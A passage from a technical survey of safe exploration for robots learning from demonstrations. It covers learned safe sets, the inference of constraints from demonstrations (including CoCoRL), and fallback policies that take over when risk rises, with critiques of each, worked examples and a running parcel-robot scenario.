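Thananjeyan and colleagues gave SAVED 20 to 100 demonstrations per simulated task, and it never broke a constraint in the navigation tasks. They also taught a da Vinci surgical robot to speed up one arm's part in tying a knot. The robot learned from 100 demonstrations and had to keep the arm within about a centimetre of the demonstrated path. It succeeded in over 75% of its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour, while two other learning methods succeeded in less than 5%. After training, it tied all 20 knots it attempted,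 taking an average of 21.9 steps, compared with about 34 in the demonstrations.

The robot still broke the constraint occasionally during training, and Thananjeyan and colleagues left safety guarantees to future work. It is also unclear how well the result applies to human demonstrators, because the main text describes the knot demonstrations as hand-engineered, while a figure caption calls them human.

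### Recognising safety in camera images

Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded state works poorly with camera images, since two pictures of the same corridor can differ in thousands of pixels. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) first compresses each image into 32 numbers. A neural network then estimates whether a state belongs to the safe set, using successful trips as positive examples and all other data as negative ones.

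This creates a problem when a trip starts well and then fails. Its early states may be perfectly safe, but they now count as negative examples. To reduce this bias, LS3 trains the network $f_S$ towards the target

$$\max\big\{\mathbb 1[s_t \text{ lies on a successful trip}],\;\gamma_S\, f_S(s_{t+1})\big\},$$

where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_S$ is a constant between 0 and 1. A state on a failed trip therefore gets some credit if the next state looks safe. With $\gamma_S = 0.9$, a state just before one rated 0.9 gets a target of 0.81. With $\gamma_S = 0.3$, it gets 0.27.

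Another network learns to recognise constraint violations from examples, so planning does not need a hand-written rule, but someone has to provide the violations. A plan is acceptable if the estimated chance of a violation is at most 20% at each step and the first network's rating of the final state meets a threshold, which starts at 0.8 in most tasks. If the search finds no such plan, the program multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and searches again, which lowers the standard for a safe return.

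The table gives results over all training episodes in three simulated tasks. Scripts or simple controllers produced the demonstrations.

| Task | Successful demonstrations | Other recordings | Success rate | Violation rate | Violation rate without the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving round an obstacle | 50 | 50 violations | 98.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 50 | 50 violations, 100 short random runs | 87.0% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
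| Pushing three blocks | 500 | 300 random or violating runs | 64.8% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

The safe set raised success and reduced violations in every task. But at the rate in the last row, a robot would still break the constraint about 27 times in 250 episodes. A simpler method, which copied the demonstrations and then learned from reward with a penalty for violations, had a lower violation rate of 3.3% in the pushing task. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to its lower success rate of 42.5%, since it spent less time near places where it could violate the constraint.

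LS3 was also tested on a physical da Vinci robot, which had to guide a cable round an obstacle, using 420 successful demonstrations and 150 random runs. LS3 found faster movements than the demonstrator's and broke the constraint less often than two comparison methods, neither of which learned the task.

The number of steps the robot plans ahead limits how far it explores from the safe set. Wilcox and colleagues used three to five steps. In the pushing task, planning one step ahead kept the robot so close to the safe set that it eventually stopped finding better routes. When it planned too many steps ahead, it strayed too far and relied on inaccurate predictions.

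### When the safe set shrinks

With too few demonstrations, a learned safe set can shrink. Quessy and colleagues ran the LS3 procedure with different numbers of demonstrations on three simulated navigation tasks, all using camera images:

- In SimplePointBot, the agent controls its velocity and has to get round a block. It failed with fewer than 125 demonstrations.
- In Bottleneck, it controls its velocity and has to pass through a narrow pipe between two chambers without touching the walls. It failed with fewer than 50.
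- In SimpleVelocityBot, it has to get round a block by controlling its acceleration, and it can't observe its own velocity. It failed to learn a reliable policy with every number they tried.

The failures were nearly all-or-nothing because each miss makes later misses more likely. An agent with little data often misses the goal. Each miss adds negative examples, which lower the safety ratings of the states the agent passed through, including the starting state. This leaves the agent fewer places where a plan may end. In SimplePointBot, the safe set had practically vanished after 50 updates and the agent stayed where it started.

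A rough calculation shows why the number of demonstrations matters. Suppose the network rates each state at the average of its training targets. A successful demonstration gives the starting state a target of 1. A failed trip gives it at most 0.3, because Quessy and colleagues set $\gamma_S = 0.3$. With 25 successful demonstrations, the rating after 50 failures is at most

$$\frac{25\times 1+50\times 0.3}{75}\approx 0.53 .$$

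With 125 successful demonstrations, it can still be as high as 0.8.

The thresholds may not carry over to other experiments. Wilcox and colleagues' first task closely resembles SimplePointBot, and their agent succeeded in 98.8% of episodes with 50 successful demonstrations and 50 violations. Quessy and colleagues needed at least 125 demonstrations, and they don't discuss the difference or state how many of the 125 were violations. The demonstrations came from hand-designed controllers. For example, to produce a violation in SimplePointBot, the controller moved in a random direction for 15 steps and then straight toward the block.

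If the parcel robot's safe set collapses, the robot stays at the entrance, where it can't fall down the stairwell but can't deliver anything either. If it must still make the delivery, it needs a fallback, such as the cautious policy in Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER.

### Forgetting failures

Quessy and colleagues' remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, deletes recent failures from the training data. After every 25 episodes, the program drops those episodes if the agent's normalised return (its total reward) is below 0.5. The safe set then still extends towards the goal. With this change, the agent needed 25 demonstrations instead of 125 to learn SimplePointBot, and it learned SimpleVelocityBot with 125. The method assumes that the original data include some successful trips.

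The deleted episodes may be the only record of a newly discovered hazard. Suppose the robot fails on 20 of its 25 trips because it gets lost, and on one of those 20 it also falls through a rotten floor. The program drops all 25 trips. The networks will already have trained on the fall for a while, but their estimate of the danger may fade once later training excludes it. The rule for dropping episodes doesn't preserve such evidence, because the reward in these tasks measures only how quickly the agent reaches the goal.

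Quessy and colleagues argue that forgetting also makes the constraint estimates more accurate. Their results leave this uncertain, because the paper reports the agent's returns but not how often it broke a constraint. The new method could well have caused more collisions during learning, since an agent that sits still will have fewer collisions than one that keeps trying.

Quessy and colleagues' algorithm deletes failed trips from all the data. A designer could probably avoid most of this loss by deleting them only from the data that train the safe set and the estimate of remaining cost. The networks that predict movement and recognise violations could still train on every trip, since a fall is accurate evidence of where the floor is missing.

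### Varied demonstrations

Quessy and colleagues also compared three sources of data for SimplePointBot, this time giving the agent its exact position instead of images. Each set had 200 demonstrations, half successes and half violations. Hand-designed controllers produced all the demonstrations in the first set. A trained agent produced the successes in the second. In the third, a program produced both the successes and the violations by learning four distinct behaviours, without a controller to copy.

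The agent learned fastest from the hand-designed controllers. With the other two sets, it needed more episodes to reach the goal reliably, partly because the agents that supplied the successful runs had trouble stopping at the goal. But after 50 episodes, the third set had led to a larger safe set than the first. Quessy and colleagues conclude that varied data make exploration safer by giving an agent a better understanding of how it can fail. The larger safe set fits this explanation, but it could also include unsafe states, and the paper doesn't report violations for this comparison either.

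To collect this variety, the program trained for 4 million steps, with a penalty for hitting the block so that it didn't get stuck there. This preparation for safe exploration takes only computing time in a simulator, but in a real building the robot would explore unsafely for millions of steps.

With human demonstrators, a designer could seek variety in other ways, such as by having each person start from a different door. Twenty such demonstrations would cover more of the floor than twenty along the main corridor, but with less evidence that each part is safe. None of the experiments above compared these options.

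### Safe places the robot can't reach

Even with plenty of varied data, a robot that expands its safe set step by step may never reach some safe places. Suppose the building has an annexe with a sound floor, reachable only by a three-metre gangway that appears in no recording. The robot has no evidence that the gangway will hold, and it can collect that evidence only by going onto it.

Whether the robot can extend its safe set across the gangway depends on how far one observation generalises. Suppose the robot needs a floor that bears 150 kilograms, and the designer knows that floor strength changes by at most 30 kilograms per metre. If the last tested spot bears 210 kilograms, the floor must be strong enough for the next two metres. The robot can move forward, test again and continue. If part of the gangway bears only 140 kilograms, the robot stops before it, however strong the floor is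 on the other side. If the gangway is steel and the corridor is concrete, the 30-kilogram limit no longer applies where they meet because the strength may jump there, so the robot has to stop at the join even if the gangway is strong enough.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, describe this limit precisely for an agent that doesn't know exactly how its actions change its state. The agent keeps a set of models that are consistent with its data. They define three sets of policies, all of which must respect the constraints and bring the agent back to the safe set:

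$$\Pi^{\text{pessimistic}}\subseteq\Pi^{\text{true}}\subseteq\Pi^{\text{optimistic}} .$$

The pessimistic set contains policies that succeed under every model not yet ruled out, the true set contains those that succeed in reality, and the optimistic set contains those that succeed under at least one of the remaining models.

The agent follows only pessimistic policies, but it chooses one that would lead somewhere informative according to some model. If that model is right, the agent arrives there and takes a useful measurement; otherwise, it ends up somewhere else and learns from the error. Either way, the set of models shrinks and the pessimistic set grows.

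Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe throughout and learns its dynamics to within a chosen tolerance in finite time, although noise limits how small that tolerance can be. The agent never needs to be reset to its starting state. They assume that the agent starts with a safe set and knows its constraints, that the noise is bounded, and that the dynamics are smooth, with a known bound on their complexity.

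However, the guarantee covers only safe policies connected to the pessimistic set through a continuous series of other safe policies. Prajapat and colleagues explain that an agent can't hope to discover disconnected safe policies, because that would mean carrying out policies that might be unsafe.

Two policies can be disconnected even if they start and end in the same places. Suppose there is a pit in the middle of a hall, with room to pass on either side. A robot that knows the left-hand route could try steering a little further right each time, but it would steer into the pit before it reached the right-hand route. Tossing a coin to choose between the two routes would be safe, and some methods for inferring constraints use mixtures of this kind, but the robot would first have to know both routes. It might still learn the right-hand route by going round the pit and approaching from the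 far side, though the guarantee doesn't cover this.

A longer planning horizon doesn't solve the problem of the annexe. In Rosolia and Borrelli's method, a robot that plans ten steps ahead can never be more than nine steps from a recorded state. With a horizon of 100 steps, it could plan a visit to the annexe and back, but it would have to cross the gangway, which nothing in the data shows to be safe.

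One recorded crossing of the gangway could add both the gangway and part of the annexe to the safe set, which no amount of cautious expansion can do. A designer with only 20 demonstrations may therefore gain more from that crossing than from a twentieth walk down the main corridor. Because the robot is heavier than a person, the demonstrator would have to steer it across instead of walking, and accept the risk that it falls.

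## Inferring the limits the demonstrator respected

A safe set grown from recordings makes no distinction between unvisited places, but people often have a reason for avoiding a place. If visitors keep walking round the workshop when the way through it is much shorter, the shortcut is probably off limits. *Constraint inference* means working out from demonstrations which limits the demonstrator respected. A robot that has these limits doesn't need a recording of every safe place, and it can apply them to tasks that nobody demonstrated.

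*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The reward favours reaching a goal quickly, so an agent trained in a simulator takes the lower bridge. In the real world there is a lion on that bridge, and an expert who knows this takes the longer route over the upper one. By comparing the expert's route with the reward, the agent can infer that it must avoid the lower bridge, without knowing anything about lions.

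### Finding the ban that best explains the walks

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They assume that the designer knows the reward and how actions change the state, and that people take better routes more often but not always. Without any constraints, a route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has a probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$. A set of constraints $C$ removes some routes, and the rest share the probability. The probability of $N$ demonstrations is then

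$$P(\text{demonstrations}\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)},$$

or zero if any demonstration breaks $C$. Only $Z(C)$ depends on the constraints. The best explanation is therefore the set of constraints that rules out as much probability as possible without ruling out a demonstration.

Suppose there are three routes to the lift, each minute costs one unit of reward, and all 20 visitors take the corridor.

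| Route | Time | Expected share of walks | Expected share if the workshop is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the workshop | 1 minute | 72% | 0 |
| Along the corridor | 2 minutes | 27% | 95% |
| Across the yard | 5 minutes | 1% | 5% |

Forbidding the workshop makes the 20 walks more than 100 billion times as probable. Forbidding the yard as well multiplies their probability by only 2.6, because few people would have gone that way anyway. A learner that only maximises this probability would still forbid the yard. If it can choose any set of constraints, it will forbid everything that nobody demonstrated.

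Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, starting with the one that best explains the recorded routes. They stop when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the recorded and predicted routes by less than a threshold. In the example, forbidding the workshop reduces the divergence by 1.28 nats, and forbidding the yard reduces it by another 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, which worked well in their experiments, the robot may still use the yard.

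This stopping rule ignores the number of demonstrations. A single walk along the corridor also gives a reduction of 1.28 nats, so the robot would forbid the workshop after one walk. Yet an unconstrained visitor would take the corridor about one time in four. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry found that more demonstrations led to fewer false constraints. The rate of false constraints was high with fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold.

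Even with 100 demonstrations, the method missed a real constraint in the grid. Agents weren't allowed to move diagonally up and to the left, but the goal was to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move anyway. The omission does no harm as long as the task stays the same, but the learned constraints wouldn't stop an agent later sent to a goal on the upper left from making the forbidden move.

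Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 human volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from earlier walks through the same space without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

The method can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one of the 20 visitors cuts through the workshop, the method assigns probability zero to a ban on entering it, even if the other 19 visitors avoided it.

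### Replacing the list of bans with a network

Scobee and Sastry's method checks candidate constraints one by one, which works only if there are few enough states to list. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ that rates each state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps:

1. A policy learns to maximise the known reward while staying within what the network currently allows.
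2. The network's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\operatorname*{average}_{\tau\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}} g(\tau)\;-\;\operatorname*{average}_{\tau\,\in\,\text{runs of the policy}} g(\tau),$$

where the policy is the one from step 1, $g(\tau)$ is the change in $\theta$ that most quickly raises the logarithm of the rating of trajectory $\tau$, and the rating of a whole trajectory is the product of the ratings along it. This raises the ratings of what people did and lowers the ratings of what the policy did. Where the two agree, the changes cancel. Where the policy has found a rewarding route that people avoid, the ratings fall. An extra term favours ratings close to 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

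Anwar and colleagues report that agents with different bodies or rewards can use the learned constraints. However, step 1 searches for routes that people avoided but the network doesn't yet forbid. This is harmless in a simulator without the lion, but a robot that ran step 1 in the real world would try the lower bridge.

When outcomes are random, even a cautious person may accept a small risk, and a recording doesn't show how much risk they were willing to take. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) partly addresses this problem by extending the calculation to environments with random outcomes and estimating the demonstrator's risk tolerance together with the constraints. The method again requires a known objective.

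### Forbidden, useless or merely unvisited

Suppose none of the 20 walks enters the far corner of the workshop. The recordings would be the same whether the corner has a pit, has nothing anyone needs, or was missed by chance because there were only 20 walks.

A known reward helps to separate these explanations. If a route through the corner would have saved every visitor a minute, it was useful, and 20 people are unlikely to have all missed it by chance. But if the reward is wrong, the inference can be wrong too. Suppose visitors avoid the workshop because it is noisy, while the designer's reward counts only time. The robot then infers a safety limit that doesn't exist and loses a shortcut. Missing a real limit is more dangerous. If the designer assumes that the door to the lift shaft leads nowhere useful, the reward already explains why nobody opened it, so the robot infers no limit. It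 may then open the door if a later task gives it a reason to.

Limits on movement can be ambiguous even where the demonstrator went. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes how one recorded hand movement may fit several kinds of joint, such as a slide or a hinge. Force measurements could identify the joint, but people who know a task well tend to make fewer of the contacts that provide those measurements. In the paper, the robot instead explores by making the movements that best distinguish the candidate joints. This is reasonable for a cupboard door, but a robot that explores a ledge this way may fall.

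### Safe blends of safe behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), a method that doesn't require the demonstrators' rewards to be known. The demonstrators can each pursue a different goal, as long as they all respect the same limits. For example, drivers at a crossroads want to go to different places but share the rules of the road.

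The designer first chooses $d$ *features*, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state and action, such as whether the robot is near an edge. The *feature expectations* of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals it accumulates on average:

$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Lindner and colleagues assume that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights $\phi_j$. The expected total cost is then $J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi)$, and a safe policy must keep it below an unknown budget $\xi_j$. The number of constraints can also be unknown.

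Given $k$ safe demonstrators with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, CoCoRL accepts a new policy if its feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs:

$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1 .$$

The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the points. The safety proof takes one line:

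$$J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^\top\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i J_j(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j .$$

If all the costs are within the budget, their average is too. The proof requires the demonstrators to be safe, but not skilful or efficient.

Suppose the features count steps near an edge and steps in the dark, and three demonstrators have expectations of (1, 4), (3, 1) and (2, 2). CoCoRL accepts a policy with expectations (2, 2.3), because

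$$(2,\,2.3)=0.3\,(1,4)+0.3\,(3,1)+0.4\,(2,2).$$

The robot could achieve these values by choosing one of the three people at random before each walk and imitating that person. But any policy with the same values qualifies, including one that takes a route nobody demonstrated.

CoCoRL rejects a policy with expectations (1, 1), even though that policy spends less time near edges and in the dark than the person at (2, 2). No demonstrator has a value below 1 on the first feature, so the only weighted average of the demonstrators with a first value of exactly 1 is (1, 4).

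### Why the method can't accept more

The rejection looks foolish only because we know that edges and darkness are dangerous. CoCoRL has no information about whether higher or lower feature values are more dangerous. If the features instead counted floor tests and pauses to look round, (1, 1) would describe the most careless policy.

With $x$ and $y$ as the two expectations, the hull in the example is a triangle defined by three inequalities:

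$$3x+2y\le 11,\qquad 2x+y\ge 6,\qquad x+y\ge 4 .$$

These could be the true limits, since all three demonstrators satisfy them, but (1, 1) violates two of them. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints and rewards makes every demonstrator optimal and that policy unsafe. So no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

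Further assumptions can help a great deal. If the designer knows that more of either feature can only increase the cost, they could also accept any policy that has no more of either feature than some point in the hull. This would include (1, 1).

The opposite conclusion can follow if we assume that each demonstrator did the best they could within the limits, for some unknown reward that is also a weighted sum of the features. The person at (2, 2) could have behaved like either of the others but didn't. Unless all three options suited them equally well, they must have wanted to keep both features low. They would then have preferred (1, 1), so the limits must have forbidden it. Lindner and colleagues generalise this argument to a set of policies that are certainly unsafe. The argument uses the original idea of constraint inference, that people who pass up something better were probably not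 allowed to have it, but doesn't require knowing the reward. However, a demonstrator's failure to notice a better option also counts as evidence of a limit.

With one demonstrator, the hull is a single point, so the robot can't deviate from that person's feature expectations. With two, it is a line segment. With twenty, it has at most 19 dimensions, however many features there are.

### Choosing the features

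The number of features determines how much freedom the robot has. Suppose people walk past either side of the pit in the middle of the hall, and the only feature is distance from the left-hand wall. A route down the middle has the average of the two recorded distances, so CoCoRL accepts it and the robot falls in. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the feature the designer chose can't express the cost of falling as a weighted sum.

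With a finite number of states and actions, a separate feature for each state-action pair can express any cost of the kind CoCoRL assumes. But the robot can then only blend the demonstrated policies. It will avoid both the pit and the workshop shortcut, because no demonstrator entered either. If the environment stays the same, blending brings no benefit. The reward is also a weighted sum of these features, and an average of several scores is never higher than the highest score, so the robot may as well copy whichever demonstrator suits its task best.

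A short list of features restricts the robot less. If the list includes only edges and darkness, the robot may cut through the workshop whenever its feature totals stay within the hull. The designer has to be sure the list covers every danger, including those nobody has noticed yet.

### How many walks per person

Feature expectations are averages over many walks, so the designer needs more than one recording per person to estimate them. Theorem 5 in the paper gives a number of walks meant to ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy in the estimated hull exceeds a budget by more than $\varepsilon$. The printed number is too small in some cases because of a slip in applying McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality uses the square of the amount by which one recording can change the average, but the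 paper omits the square.

This example uses 20 demonstrators, four features, four constraints, $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=1$, which is the cost of the worst possible first step of a walk. The results below are for $k$ demonstrators and $n$ constraints.

| Version of the bound | Formula | Walks per demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | $\dfrac{d\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$ | about 1,500 |
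| With the square, and the range used in the proof | $\dfrac{d^2\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$ | about 590,000 |
| With the square, and a tighter range | $\dfrac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$ | about 37,000 |

The tighter range is valid because each step has a cost of at most 1, so the discounted cost of a walk can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. Even with this range, 20 people would have to record about 740,000 walks in total in the worst case. People whose walks vary little would need far fewer.

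When there is only one recording per person, Lindner and colleagues suggest relying on other assumptions, such as that every recorded trajectory is safe. The designer can then form the hull directly from the recordings. The assumption is plausible for a limit on time spent near edges, because a recording shows how long the person spent there. It is less convincing for accidents, because a person who runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of falling will nearly always produce a recording without a fall.

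A separate theorem gives a number of demonstrators that is enough for the robot to perform as well as the true limits allow. It assumes that the feature expectations are exact, that the demonstrators act optimally, and that their goals come from the same distribution as the robot's future tasks. If the true safe set is a triangle, 244 demonstrators are enough to give the robot a 95% chance of performing that well on its next task. A more careful calculation from the same proof lowers this to 22. The number rises steeply with the number of features, because the safe set then tends to have many more corners.

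### Results in grids and at a crossroads

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL in simulated 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that had limits on how often the agent could visit them. Across 100 random seeds per experiment, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies and approached the best safe performance as it received more demonstrations.

They compared it with methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations. None of these methods learned safe policies, not even one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. An example from the paper shows why a reward can't always replace a limit. Suppose two corridors have weak floors, and the robot may use each for at most half of its trips. The only safe policy is to choose at random. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must be the same for both corridors, but then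 always taking the left one is optimal too. A penalty learned under one reward can also be too weak under another. For example, a fine that deters a driver who is slightly late may not deter one who is about to miss a flight.

Another comparison method copied every demonstrator perfectly and picked the best copy for each new task. In the grids, it matched CoCoRL while the environment stayed the same. When the researchers removed the randomness from the agent's movements, the copies became unsafe, but CoCoRL's policies stayed safe.

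The other test was a simulated crossroads with other cars, using five random seeds and synthetic demonstrations. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve a high return. After learning from drivers who turned left or right, it drove straight on safely. It also stayed safe when the demonstrations came from cautious drivers but the other cars in the test drove aggressively. Perfect copies of the demonstrators did better than CoCoRL in the original setting, but they did much worse on the new route and broke the limits among aggressive drivers. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored limits that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit.

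The standard for safety was loose, because the limits allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps. The researchers also helped the method a lot by restricting the features to the four events that the true limits concerned (speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road). They say it also works with all nine features but needs more demonstrations, and more varied ones.

CoCoRL's guarantee covers the policy it returns but not the search for that policy. The researchers searched for a policy inside the hull by trying many random controllers and keeping the best, and some of those controllers may crash. When the search found no policy in the hull, the car used a default controller that stopped before the crossroads and earned no reward. The parcel robot would need either a good simulator of the building for this search or a way to explore safely within the inferred limits.

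CoCoRL also doesn't protect against a demonstrator who breaks a limit. If the true limit on the second feature were 3.5, the demonstrator at (1, 4) would have broken it, and the hull would contain other policies that break it too.

### Assuming the worst about the reward

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, also plan for the worst case, but their uncertainty is about the reward. The agent considers the set $\mathcal R$ of all rewards that are consistent with what it has seen from experts, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

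$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;J_r(\pi).$$

In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, an agent has to cross a field with a blue block and a yellow block, whose effects it doesn't know. An expert has shown it how to cross a field with only the blue block, and steered away from that block. The agent then avoids both blocks, the blue one because the expert did and the yellow one because it knows nothing about it. After another expert crosses a field with only the yellow block, the agent learns that the yellow block is harmless and uses more of the field on that side.

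A pessimistic method's behavior should change this way after a useful demonstration, and here it took only one more expert policy. But the method has no separate limit on harm. It represents danger only as low reward, so a large enough reward elsewhere can make up for entering a dangerous place, unless the set $\mathcal R$ includes rewards that penalize the danger extremely heavily. CoCoRL's limits, by contrast, hold whatever the reward for the new task is.

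### Learning from fewer or less consistent demonstrations

A demonstration is most informative where the demonstrator goes right up to a limit. If a driver who wants to save time stays exactly two metres from the edge of the dock, the limit is probably two metres. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use this idea when the designer knows the form of the limit but not its value. They use one recorded trajectory to learn how the robot moves, and then look for the value that would make that trajectory optimal.

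| Simulated robot | True limit | Inferred from one trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.048 |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | −3 | −2.98 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | −3 | −2.05 |

The limit inferred for the ant is much higher than the true one, but this error is safe because the robot has to keep its position above the limit. An earlier method, which also used data from less successful policies, inferred −3.99, which would have let the ant move past the true limit.

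If the form of the limit is unknown, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network on simulated variations of the demonstrations. Their program makes small random changes to the recorded actions, predicts the results with the learned model, and keeps the variations whose predicted reward is higher than the original's. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these must break a limit, since otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. The network is trained to rate them as forbidden, without a robot having to carry them out.

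In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier method. Planners using the inferred areas still broke the limits in 4% to 9% of time steps, partly because they cut across corners, which they did even with a perfect map. With more complex simulated robots, the method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the earlier method. These tests each used 50,000 recorded transitions, 25 times as many as the parcel robot has.

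Zhang and colleagues' main method requires a known reward and a demonstrator who maximises it. Both requirements are hard to meet with cautious exploratory demonstrations. If a visitor stays five metres from the dock because they don't know where it ends, the method will infer a five-metre limit, since it can't distinguish the visitor's uncertainty from a rule. The robot will then be safe but overcautious.

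*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) trains a model to infer one robot's physical limits from demonstrations of it working with another robot. In a task with two robot arms on mobile bases, the error fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight, where 0 means that every inferred limit is correct. Watching the unconstrained partner also helped, because the two robots are physically connected and the partner has to adjust to the constrained robot's limits. The model had to be trained first, so the eight demonstrations weren't its only data.

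Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the limits that a group of experts share from each expert's own preferences, even when their objectives conflict. This would help with visitors who avoid the workshop because of the noise, provided that some of the others don't mind it.

Designers can also choose which demonstrations to collect. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) keeps an estimate of the unknown limits and its uncertainty, and repeatedly asks for a demonstration between a start and a goal chosen to reduce that uncertainty. The parcel robot, for example, might ask a person to walk between two points on opposite sides of the workshop. If the person walks straight through, the floor there is probably sound, and if they go round, the robot has evidence of a limit.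 The person must already know the building, because a first-time visitor would have to discover the pit by walking towards it.

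## Handing control to a cautious policy when risk rises

The limits a robot infers from demonstrations may be incomplete, so it can respect all of them and still end up in danger. A designer can prepare for this by giving the robot two policies. One explores and learns from reward. The other, the *fallback policy*, is cautious and comes from demonstrations, a simulator or other earlier data. At every step, a takeover rule determines which policy acts. The exploring policy can take risks as long as the rule switches to the fallback policy while that policy can still get the robot out of danger.

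### A teacher for unknown territory

The algorithm that García and Fernández introduced in 2012, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), has a very simple takeover rule. It stores *cases*, each consisting of a state and an action to take there. A state $s$ counts as known if it lies close enough to a stored state $s_i$:

$$\min_i \lVert s-s_i\rVert\le\theta .$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher performs the task. Learning has two stages:

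1. The agent starts with no cases. In an unknown state, the teacher acts and the program stores the state and the teacher's action. In a known state, the agent repeats the action from the nearest case. The teacher gradually has less to do.
2. The agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the stored actions. If this takes it into an unknown state, the teacher acts until the agent is back in known territory. Episodes with a total reward close to the best so far supply new cases and improved actions.

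The first stage needs a teacher who is present while the agent acts. In a simulated helicopter task, García and Fernández also tried storing everything the teacher did in 100 episodes, about 600,000 cases, but the resulting copy of the teacher kept crashing. When the teacher stepped in as the copy flew, fewer than 50,000 cases were enough to hover without a crash, because they covered states that the copy itself had reached, as in DAgger. The parcel robot would therefore need a person on call for dozens of trips, instead of 20 walks recorded in advance.

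In the second stage, $\sigma$ controls the trade-off between safety and improvement. In a simulated parking task, the agent had no collisions with $\sigma = 0.0009$ but performed only slightly better than before. The best total reward came with $\sigma = 0.09$, which caused an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts. In the helicopter task and a business simulation, small values of $\sigma$ also avoided crashes and bankruptcies but brought little improvement, while near-optimal performance came with some failures.

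How dangerous exploration becomes also depends on where the reward lies. In a pole-balancing task, the agent earned most with the pole upright in the middle of the track, so its known territory shrank towards that position, away from the states where the pole falls. In the parking task, the shorter routes passed closer to an obstacle, and the known territory moved towards it. The parcel robot's task is more like parking, because a shortcut may run along the edge of the loading dock.

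Known states are safe only while conditions stay the same. When García and Fernández turned off exploration ($\sigma = 0$) but tripled the standard deviation of the car's steering noise, a policy that had been free of collisions hit the wall repeatedly. They also point out that failures are unavoidable where known states border directly on dangerous ones. The teacher takes over only once the agent is in an unknown state, so an agent that goes over the edge of the dock is already falling by then.

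### Learning the takeover rule from failures

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, test each action before the agent carries it out. A neural network called a safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the action will lead to a violation. If $c_t$ is 1 when the current state breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise, the critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

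When the critic's risk estimate for the exploring policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a recovery policy trained only to reduce estimated risk acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy both learn from recorded violations before the agent starts exploring.

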